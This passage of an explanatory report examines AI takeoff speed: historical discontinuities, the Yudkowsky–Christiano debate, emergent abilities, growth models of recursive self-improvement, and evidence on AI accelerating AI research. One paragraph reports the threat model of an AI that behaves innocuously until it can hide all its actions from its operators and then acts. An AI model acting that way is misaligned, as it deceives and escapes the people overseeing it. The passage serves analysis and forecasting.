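- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic (speed of crossing)
- the George Washington Bridge (length of span)
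- the Paris Gun of the First World War (altitude)
- nuclear weapons (explosive power per weight)
- the intercontinental missile (speed of delivering a weapon)
- a ceramic that superconducts above 90 kelvin (temperature of superconduction)

Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) contained such a jump. Because AI Impacts had looked for abrupt cases, it treats its frequencies as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. The 32% also covers each trend's whole recorded history, often centuries long. In any one year, the average trend had about a one in a thousand chance of a large, robust jump.

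The size of a jump depends on which curve a researcher extends. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But British warships, used as a proxy for ships in general, had been growing along a steeper curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early. By many measures, shipbuilders then took forty years to build anything larger. Solomonoff's equations also reach infinity in a finite time, but a real trend can follow such a curve for a long time and then leave it, as ship sizes did.

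AI Impacts (2015) also counted an average of two large jumps per trend in product features, such as ship size, but none in the six trends that came closest to measuring how well a product serves its main purpose. Six trends is a small sample, but the difference matters for AI because developers work hard on its main purpose.

### Nuclear weapons and penicillin

Engineers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT would do the same work as one kilogram of it. Gunpowder rated about 0.5, and the best chemical explosives of the early 1940s, roughly 1,100 years later, rated about 2. That is two doublings, or one every 550 years. In 1945, the nuclear bomb known as Fat Man rated about 4,500. That increase is a little over eleven doublings, which would have taken about 6,100 years at the old pace. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, which uses unrounded figures,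 puts the jump at about 7,000 years of earlier progress. Other ways of estimating the earlier trend still give more than 3,000.

The evidence is thin, but it shows no leap in explosive power per dollar with the same bombs. In 2014 dollars, producing one more Fat Man cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or about $111,000 with the cost of the Manhattan Project spread over the first nine bombs. TNT had cost around $10,500 a ton in 1920, although that price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. The cost advantage seems to have come later. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that by 1950, with more than a hundred weapons in stock, nuclear bombing was about ten times cheaper than firebombing for the same number of deaths.

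Penicillin, by contrast, was a famous breakthrough that left no jump in the record. AI Impacts examined its effect on syphilis, an important early use. American deaths from the disease fell steeply around the time the drug arrived, but the fastest fall came slightly before doctors could have used it widely, and no year was more than ten years ahead of the trend. Treatment was already improving radically when penicillin appeared. The previous drug, nicknamed the "magic bullet", worked nearly as well in patients who took it, but was much more unpleasant. Not long before penicillin, doctors were still using mercury and had begun infecting patients with malaria on purpose. Penicillin probably helped most by reducing the total burden on patients, including side effects, but the researchers had no good figures for this.

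### Does a weaker version come first?

Paul Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* is the best-known case against a sudden leap. He predicted a "slow takeoff", in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% in recent years, so even a slow takeoff would be faster than any growth in the world's economic history.

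Christiano argued that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably have a slightly worse one that affects growth and military power almost as much. The most powerful system would therefore arrive in a world that weaker systems had already transformed. Much of his reasoning is economic. If a developer can raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier someone could almost certainly have profited by spending half as much on one that only transformed it.

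Human evolution looks like a counterexample, since chimpanzees have brains much like ours and almost no technology. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting for usefulness, and that a trait can change abruptly when nothing is selecting for it. AI developers do try to make their systems useful, so he expected usefulness to rise more evenly. AI Impacts' figures on product features fit this explanation, although the researchers did not measure the effort put into improving each feature.

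Change can be continuous and still be fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. Tom Davidson, the researcher whose model the article discusses, expected AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

### Thresholds

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about the essay in September 2021. Yudkowsky granted that a powerful invention nearly always has a precursor, but denied that the precursor must have nearly the same effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor became self-sustaining, the pile was almost self-sustaining but produced hardly any power. He also asked which cryptocurrency, a year before Bitcoin, had used 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and carried a tenth as many transactions.

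The reactor example depends on the multiplication factor, the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the last. If a pile starts with a million neutrons and gets no more from outside, about 45 remain after 10,000 generations with a factor of 0.999, compared with about 22 billion with a factor of 1.001. Yudkowsky expected self-improving AI to have a similar threshold, where a tiny change in the design produces a completely different outcome.

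This analogy is unrelated to the 7,000-year jump in explosive power. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) separates the two because people tend to merge them. The jump came from the gap between chemical and nuclear energy, with no energy source in between, and AI has no obvious counterpart to that gap. Chain reactions don't explain the jump, because older explosives relied on them too.

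As with Good's successive machines, growth can still be slow after crossing the threshold. At a factor of 1.001, the number of neutrons doubles about every 690 generations. That is quick in a reactor, but if each generation were an AI model that took three months to build, doubling would take more than 170 years. Yudkowsky expected larger gains and shorter generations, because developers could run a working AI on a hundred times as many chips, and it could think some thoughts ten thousand times as fast as a person.

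Christiano replied that if AI one day doubles the speed of AI research, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. He thought AI would overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were, and saw no reason why this should wait until its abilities were doubling every ten seconds. He did accept one route to a sudden takeoff, in which people refuse to use AI in AI research, or are unable to, and then abruptly start using it.

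Yudkowsky also described thresholds outside the AI. A system has good reason to do nothing suspicious while it can hide only 95% of what it does from its operators, but it may act once it can hide everything. Regulation could keep weaker systems out of most of the economy, so he expected ordinary growth to continue until the world ended, leaving no time for Christiano's four-year doubling.

The history of flight supports Yudkowsky up to a point. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane could reach about 30 miles an hour, about as fast as the record-holding ocean liner of 1909. Aircraft improved steadily after that, but they did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when they could first fly far enough. By then they were about four times as fast as the fastest liner, a jump AI Impacts estimates was equivalent to 351 years of progress at the earlier rate. Gradual progress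 in range and speed had produced a sudden leap in the speed of Atlantic crossings. Yet anyone who had plotted the range of aircraft against the known width of the ocean could have predicted this leap.

Nobody knows the equivalent distance for AI. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this its main objection to forecasting from trends, on the grounds that people can often extend a steady line by a year or two but cannot tell what will happen in the world when the line reaches a given height. The objection is fair, and it applies equally to confident forecasts of slow and fast takeoffs.

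In the same debate, Christiano expected coding assistants to start out poor and improve gradually until they sped up programming very significantly. That is broadly what happened. The weaker versions also made money, as he had expected. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. This supports Christiano's account of the approach to the threshold, but Yudkowsky never denied that useful systems might come before it.

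### The dispute over emergent abilities

Language models have also improved in leaps. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the small models' scores. Versions of the language model GPT-3 scored close to zero on simple arithmetic until they had about 13 billion adjustable numbers, and then improved sharply. If abilities can appear without warning, Christiano's weaker version may give little warning of what a stronger one can do.

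Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these leaps came from the way researchers marked the answers. More than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on one large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring rules, both of which gave no credit for a near miss. When they marked GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct string of digits, the sudden gain became a smooth one. (Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact matching might have this effect.)

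For example, suppose a task has ten steps, and a model gets each step right with the same probability, independently of the others. If an answer counts only when all ten steps are correct, the model's score is the accuracy per step raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per step | Tasks with all ten steps correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
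| 99% | 90.4% |

Accuracy per step rises almost evenly from model to model, but the score barely changes across the first three models and then rises sharply. A short test exaggerates the effect. On 100 tasks, the models with 50% and 60% accuracy per step would each most likely score zero, so a researcher might report that they lacked the ability altogether.

However, the leap is real for users whichever score is chosen. Someone who needs all ten steps done correctly gets almost nothing from the 70% model and a lot from the 99% model. People can see the leap coming if they think to use the smoother measure.

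Later work did not fully support either paper. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until prediction error fell below a certain point, even with smooth scores, which looks like a real threshold. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) showed that extra training on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, which can give some warning of when it will appear in stronger models without that training. The abrupt gains were thus partly an artefact of scoring, and some of the remaining ones were at least partly predictable.

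### A faster trend since 2024

Broad measures of capability avoid some of the problems with single tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested four: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon (on a logarithmic scale), an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It then compared how well each curve predicted the next six months of results when fitted only to earlier ones.

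The first three measures had accelerated. The best description was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the test does not pin down an exact growth rate. Nor does it isolate reasoning as the cause, because within a few months developers also began spending more computation on each answer and training more heavily on problems with checkable solutions. (What AI itself contributed inside the laboratories is a separate matter.)

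WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not trained models much for these conditions. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so an acceleration would be hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers. Progress on abilities that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

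Progress can speed up without a discontinuity, which requires a single step to cover many years of progress at the earlier pace. On the capabilities index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. The gain was 20 points in 14 months, or about 17 a year. If the earlier pace was two to three times slower, the same gain would have taken roughly 2 to 3.5 years. It therefore came roughly one to two years early, spread over several releases, well short of the ten years AI Impacts required for even a moderate jump.

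That requirement suits pyramids better than language models, because Epoch's data on the index begin only in 2022, and in so young a field a jump worth three years could matter a great deal. Grace also found that jumps tend to coincide with changes of pace. Of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, 14 had a discontinuity at one of those changes. The reasoning models' faster trend also began with a jump, though a small one.

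In spring 2026, it was unclear whether the trend had steepened again. On Anthropic's internal index, the company's Claude Mythos model represented about six months of progress in two months. Todd thought it was too early to tell, because this was only one model and its higher price suggested it might just be about five times larger than its predecessor. Outside estimates put Mythos on the existing trend of Epoch's index. In a September 2026 data insight, Epoch estimated that the index had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, which suggests that the trend steepened once and then continued at the new rate.

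### From near zero to near full marks

Scores on individual benchmarks rose much faster than the index. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles whose rules the player must work out, and people can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best AI model scored 0.5% when the benchmark came out in March. The foundation measured 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in early September. Astra reached 99.9% on the same day with a different surrounding program, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, so the higher score came from the change of program rather than from progress over time.

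FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, took a little longer. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports a best score of about 5% when the set launched in July 2025 and a score of 97.6% for Astra in September 2026. The scores come from slightly different tests because Epoch corrected errors in the problems in June and reduced the set from 50 to 43.

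Epoch's statistical model explains how steady progress can produce such results. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^(*b* − *θ*)), where *θ* is the AI model's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty. An AI model answers about 5% of questions correctly when its ability is three units below their difficulty, and about 95% when it is three units above. If the questions are all about equally hard, nearly all of the rise in score happens within those six units, however long AI models took to reach that range.

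If we treat the ARC-AGI-3 score as a simple share of equally hard questions, the formula converts the three like-for-like results into abilities of −5.3, −0.8 and +0.5 relative to the questions' difficulty. Ability rose by about one unit a month both before and after July. Three scores are too few to establish a trend, but we can explain these without a sudden leap.

A new benchmark also has no earlier trend against which to measure a jump in years of progress. Scores start low because designers look for tasks that current models fail, and developers can then train for similar tasks. Nearly full marks on ARC-AGI-3 or FrontierMath therefore show that a particular kind of task went from infeasible to routine in six to fourteen months. That is remarkable, but it doesn't show that general ability leapt by the same proportion.

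## Under what conditions would self-improvement run away?

Past scores can show that AI progress has sped up, but not whether it would keep speeding up once AI systems did the research themselves. That depends on two opposing effects. Better software supplies more research labour, but each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. Economists combine the two effects in an equation, and much of the current disagreement is about which numbers to put into it.

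### The growth equation

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces the equation to a theory of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let *A* be the level of AI software, so that *A* doubles when a developer can get the same results with half the computation. Let *L* be the amount of research labour. Then:

growth rate of *A* = *g* × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β)

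The constant *g* sets the overall pace. The other two numbers determine how that pace changes:

- λ is the parallelisability of research. It is usually at most 1, because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts and have to coordinate. If λ = 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress about 1.5 times as fast.
- β is the rising difficulty, or how quickly the easy improvements run out. If β = 0.5, the same researchers make progress about 29% more slowly after each doubling of *A*.

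As long as people do the research, progress slows unless the field keeps recruiting. For software to improve at a steady rate, *L*^λ has to rise as fast as *A*^β. Software then doubles λ/β times whenever research labour doubles. This ratio is *r*, the returns to research. Researchers can estimate it from historical data by dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research effort.

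Now suppose that AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If new software needs half as much computation, the developer can run twice as many AI researchers. *L* then grows in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate becomes *g* × *A*^(λ−β). Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if *r* is above 1. Solomonoff's 1985 model in effect set λ to 1 and β to 0, which is why it reached infinity so soon.

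The table shows two cases with λ = 0.6 and a first doubling that takes six months.

| Doubling | β = 0.5 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| Second | 5.6 months | 6.9 months |
| Third | 5.2 months | 7.9 months |
| Fifth | 4.5 months | 10.4 months |
| Tenth | 3.2 months | 20.9 months |
| All ten together | 3.7 years | 10.1 years |

With β = 0.5, *r* is 1.2 and each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last. Infinitely many doublings would therefore take only about 15 times as long as the first, or seven and a half years. With β = 0.8, *r* is 0.75 and each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last, so progress keeps slowing but never stops.

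Even in the accelerating case, progress speeds up gradually. Its pace rises tenfold only once the software is ten billion times as efficient, which takes nearly seven years. If efficiency has a ceiling below that level, progress would stop before its pace had risen that much. An *r* above 1 is enough for progress to accelerate, but how sharply it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β.

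Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, has a simpler illustration in which λ is 1. AI researchers each write one paper a month, and their number doubles whenever efficiency does. If successive doublings need 2, 6 and 18 papers, they take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If the number of papers needed rises by only half each time, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and the whole infinite series takes eight months. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress accelerates only if each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the last.

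Self-improvement can start out very fast even if it slows down over time. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion word fragments a day, and that a researcher's working day corresponds to about 500,000 of them. That would be equivalent to about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, provided that expert-level AIs need no more computing power to run than today's models.

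Forethought guessed that an influx of this kind might cut the doubling time of software from about six months to one or two. If it fell to one month and *r* were 0.7, the next doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would still improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Forethought roughly estimates that leading AI systems now improve by a similar amount each year from software, chips and spending combined, but the thirtyfold improvement would start from systems that could already do all AI research.

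### Why no real system reaches infinity

The equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every small gain immediately helped produce the next, but real improvement happens in rounds. AI researchers find a better method, the developer uses it to build a new system, and that system joins the research. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If it never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds can take place before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. Even software that squared its own level in every round would therefore not reach infinity by that date.

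For endless rounds of self-improvement to fit into a finite time, the rounds have to shrink towards zero quickly enough. They do so if each round takes half as long as the last, like the processor doublings in Hutter's example. Rounds of 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year, and so on, also shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit.

Ord considers it highly unlikely that developers could make the generation time arbitrarily short. He describes a more plausible course in which growth speeds up while AI takes over the research and the generations get shorter. Once the generations can't get any shorter, growth settles into a fast but steady exponential, then levels off as the software approaches a ceiling. That ceiling might come from the best possible algorithms, the type of chip, the available data, or some weakness in the AI that began the process.

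Nobody knows how high the ceiling is. Forethought sees no reason to expect it to be just above the human level, because people are probably the first animals on Earth clever enough to do science, not the cleverest possible. As software approached the ceiling, *r* would have to fall to zero, because at the ceiling no amount of research could improve the software further.

Some measures of ability can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. For example, the time a system runs between mistakes becomes infinite when it stops making them, although it may be no better at anything else. Ord points out that METR's time horizon is roughly this type of measure. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task METR tests, not infinite intelligence.

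The equation also assumes that the growth rate follows a power of *A*, and other rules give quite different results. A post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) considers intelligence that improves at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, which makes growth barely faster than a straight line. The writer, who has studied computational complexity theory, finds it very plausible that designing machines has diminishing returns like those in chess, but admits that nobody can be sure. Past data can't show which rule is right, because two rules may match over the whole range measured so far and diverge later.

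### Estimates from past research

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, is the best-known evidence that research gets harder over time. As Chan and colleagues summarise it, fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed substantially more research labour to keep progressing at the same rate. According to Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's blog, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found in 2026 that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the one before, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. They think this makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

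Both findings mean that β is above zero, so a fixed number of human researchers could not sustain steady growth. They do not show that β is greater than λ. Computer chips, for example, became much harder to improve but still gave a high return on research. Forethought cites an estimate that the cost of computing halved about seven times for every doubling of cumulative research spending, although the estimate may be somewhat too high. Spending also pays for laboratories and equipment, so the figure is not directly comparable with one for AI researchers working on a fixed stock of chips.

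Forethought collected estimates of *r* for several kinds of software, all but the last from Epoch AI. The right-hand column shows what each estimate would imply for AIs improving themselves if λ were 1.

| Field | Estimated *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 1.19 |
| Linear programming (a method of planning) | 1.1 | 0.94 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.82 |
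| Learning from less data by trial and error | 1.6 | 0.77 |
| Solving logical puzzles | 3.5 | 0.61 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | 0.59 |

The last estimate is the crudest. The typical algorithm became about 28% more efficient each year, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7%, which gives a ratio of 4. Forethought considered the computer vision estimate the most relevant to advanced AI, but its plausible range is 0.8 to 2.4.

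Forethought then adjusted the figures, which leave out new abilities and most improvements that developers make after the main training run. Allowing for these raised the best guess to between 1 and 4. But past software gains came while computing power was growing rapidly, and it would not grow that way in an explosion driven by software alone, so Forethought lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2. That range includes both a slowdown and a runaway.

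Chan and colleagues used newer estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central values for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The averages are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. Each doubling would then take 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling took four and a half months, progress would become ten times as fast after about 17 months, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

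The value of λ in this calculation, 1.40, is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress more than two and a half times as fast, whereas the usual theory allows at most a doubling. Cutting λ to 1 while keeping β at 1.01 removes the acceleration. If β is also reduced to keep *r* the same, the tenfold increase takes about 23 months instead of 17. The forecast of a rapid explosion therefore depends on both λ and β, which historical data have not yet determined separately.

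Chan and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. The uncertainty ranges for two of the three areas extend well below 1. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting people who had published papers, which may miss contributors from neighbouring fields. Computing power and the number of researchers grew together, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from extra chips, which would make the estimates of *r* too high. But a more capable AI might be worth more than any number of mediocre ones, in which case counting researchers understates the benefit of better software.

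These studies are also less independent than they look. Davidson helped write both the Forethought report and the paper by Chan and colleagues, and both rely heavily on data from Epoch AI.

### How strong is the loop today?

Chan and colleagues calculated what would happen once AI did all AI research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) asked instead whether the feedback is already strong enough to keep progress accelerating if researchers, chips and other outside inputs stopped growing.

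They calculated how strong it would have to be. AI software efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so doubling efficiency takes about twice the effort. Doubling efficiency also raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points. To keep the acceleration going, those 4.5 points must in turn double research effort, so each point must increase it by about 15%.

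The actual figure has so far been lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In 2026 engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate, but even if it is right, each point raised productivity by only about 9%. The feedback would be a little more than half as strong as it needs to be for self-improvement to run away.

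The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam put the shortfall much higher. In a guest post for Noahpinion in September 2026, he estimated that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong just to sustain itself. He expects AI to improve itself eventually, but with diminishing returns, and doubts that it would run away to superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough. He also warned that he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

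In the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, Naam's estimate of a loop five to ten times too weak corresponds to a total gain in research productivity of about 1.3 to 1.6 times over those 16 points, instead of four times. In a METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Much of the difference between the two estimates could therefore depend on how far one trusts engineers' reports of their own productivity.

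The 15% threshold isn't firm either, because it assumes that the return to research effort is exactly 1. A return of 1.4 would lower it to about 11%, and a return of 1.9 to about 8%, below the 9% from Anthropic's engineers. The 9% is also an average over a period in which the effect was probably growing. Cunningham and colleagues point out that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

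Such an acceleration could also be short-lived if AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose that training a model involves two equally expensive processes, and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost falls by about half and then stops falling. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making existing models run faster, and to help less in designing new types of model.

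A software loop that is too weak to sustain itself alone might do so with the help of revenue. Better models earn more money, which pays for more chips and data, which help produce better models. Cunningham and colleagues show that these economic effects add to the software loop, so the total can pass the threshold even if each part stays below it. But building data centres takes longer than changing a program, so this kind of acceleration would be slower.

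### Compute for experiments

AI researchers need chips for their experiments as well as for running the AIs that help them. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about a tenth of its 2024 research and development computing power for final training runs and the rest for experimental work. If the number of AI researchers rose a thousandfold while the number of chips stayed the same, each would have a thousandth as much computing power for experiments.

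How much scarce compute matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Suppose ten times as many researchers with the same chips always make progress three times as fast, because they choose their experiments more carefully. Scarce compute then lowers λ to about 0.5, and an explosion is still possible if β is lower. Now suppose every useful idea needs a large test. Once the chips are fully occupied, more researchers add nothing, λ falls to zero, and any rising difficulty slows progress.

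Better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, but Chan and colleagues explain why this might not end the shortage. The same improvement also makes training more efficient, which allows developers to build more advanced models. If experiments have to grow along with those models, they will use up the compute saved. In that case, the limited data available suggest that an explosion from software alone is impossible. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labour and compute can replace each other by studying the effect of changes in their relative prices. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the results as inconclusive.

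The best reply to this objection is that small experiments can often predict the results of large ones. OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Forethought adds that a huge number of AI researchers could find errors before an experiment began, stop it as soon as the result was clear, and compare it with everything already known. They could also work on improvements that need little computing power, such as better instructions and tools for existing models.

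But small experiments may miss the most important discoveries. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when trained with a lot of computing power but relatively small ones when trained with little. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms cut the cost of the main phase of training by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models, but only 1.5 for small ones. Even if AI researchers discovered excellent methods for models a hundred times larger, they would have to wait for enough chips to use them.

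Even this evidence has another explanation. Developers have been getting more chips every year, so they have had little reason to look for anything other than methods that work on a large scale. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips might find other improvements.

An experiment could help settle the dispute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, perhaps using AI labour to save money. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many people, twice as much computing power, or both.

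### Training data

Language models have learned mostly from text on the internet. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of this text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for an AI that does the task better than they do.

Developers can partly avoid the problem in mathematics and programming, because reasoning models learn from their own attempts at tasks whose answers a computer can check. According to Noahpinion, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research can work in much the same way, since many of its results are easy to check. For example, an AI could test a change to a training program and measure whether the resulting model learned faster.

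Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, disagrees. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, he says that AI research also involves skills such as judging which questions are worth pursuing, coordinating dozens of projects and running enormous computing clusters. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads. Even if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera and explained their work aloud, Reed expects developers would need months of recordings and several attempts before they could use them well. He thinks such delays could add several years to a takeoff.

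Building training tasks by hand also takes scarce expertise. Peter McIntyre runs a company that makes them for leading AI developers, including tasks that teach models to resist hidden malicious instructions. He told the publication Transformer that the number of top experts in such attacks is limited, and that anyone who tries to go too fast will "just produce slop".

Davidson replies that AI could learn more efficiently. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, far less practice than self-driving cars have needed, so much better methods of learning must be possible. If AI researchers discovered one, a system might learn a new field from a small number of human examples. This is the strongest reply to the data objection, but it assumes that AI researchers can make a fundamental discovery, which Reed expects them to be bad at.

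A shortage of data might confine an intelligence explosion to some abilities rather than prevent it. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities needed to improve algorithms from the broad ones needed in the rest of the economy. The feedback loop depends only on the narrow ones. AI might therefore become dramatically better at programming, mathematics and designing its successors while improving slowly at work where good data are scarce and success is hard to judge, an uneven explosion of the kind Chalmers allowed for.

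### The length of training runs

The largest training runs can take three months or more, but in the forecast by Chan and colleagues, the ninth doubling of software would take only about two weeks. To keep that pace, developers would have to shorten training greatly or improve models without training new ones from scratch.

Forethought thinks developers could use gains in training efficiency both to build more powerful models and to finish training sooner. Suppose training becomes 30 times as efficient. A developer could use a factor of ten for a more powerful model and the remaining factor of three to cut a two-month run to about three weeks. Forethought argues that as long as each run is somewhat shorter than the last, long training would delay an explosion rather than prevent it. In the meantime, developers could improve existing models through shorter additional training and better tools.

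Ord doubts that such shortcuts would work indefinitely. An AI can redesign its own instructions and tools in seconds, but he expects the gains to run out quickly if the underlying model never changes. Each type of improvement probably has a minimum duration, so a schedule of ever-shorter runs must eventually reach that limit.

If each training run takes some minimum time, progress can't become infinite in a finite period, but it can still be very fast. If training always took three months and every new model made AI software three times as efficient, four generations would bring an 81-fold improvement in a year. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that software has recently improved about threefold a year. An 81-fold improvement every year would still be ordinary exponential growth, not a runaway, but it would achieve in one year what now takes four.

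## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

AI probably does speed up AI research already, at least at Anthropic, but estimates of the effect range from slight to twelvefold. Much of the spread is due to people measuring different things. A company can count the code its models write, ask its staff how much faster they work, time people with and without AI, or track how quickly its models improve. The rate of improvement matters most for an intelligence explosion, but even a clear rise in that rate doesn't show how much of the rise AI caused.

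### Shares of code and of research work

According to Anthropic's June 2026 post *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged (accepted into its shared programs) in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Output was flat from 2021 to 2024. It started rising in 2025, when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting lines for an engineer to copy, and rose faster in 2026, when models began to work on their own for longer.

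These figures show how much Anthropic uses Claude, but they are a poor guide to how much faster its engineers work. An engineer who spends as long checking Claude's code as it would have taken to write saves no time, even if Claude wrote all of it. The code may also not be good enough to use. In March 2026 METR found that software project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests. Anthropic warned that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

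METR's Thomas Kwa thinks the eightfold figure still implies a large gain. Assuming that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, Kwa (2026) found that a researcher's output more than doubled in all the standard economic models he considered. Others at METR disagree, and Kwa noted that only Claude had checked his mathematics.

A simple model of this type can produce such a number. In it, a researcher's output is *C*^*s* × *W*^(1−*s*), where *C* is the amount of code, *W* is all other work, and *s* is the weight of coding in research. If *W* stays the same, eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^*s*, which is 2 when *s* is one third and about 2.8 when *s* is one half. But if each line of the new code is worth only half as much, the multiplier for *s* = ⅓ falls from 2 to about 1.6. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumed quality of the code, which we can't test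 by counting lines.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, covers more than programming. By this index, the share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledged using its own models to make the ratings. If Claude did that 26% instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also assists with work it doesn't lead, or smaller, because people still have to supervise.

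### Asking people how much faster they are

In May 2026 METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimates were that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR gave reasons to doubt that the gains were so large. It also distinguished the change in value from how much AI speeds up the tasks people used to do and how much it speeds up the tasks they do now. These three measures can differ widely. For example, someone who uses AI to draw twenty charts that nobody would have drawn by hand may be drawing charts twenty times as fast while adding very little value.

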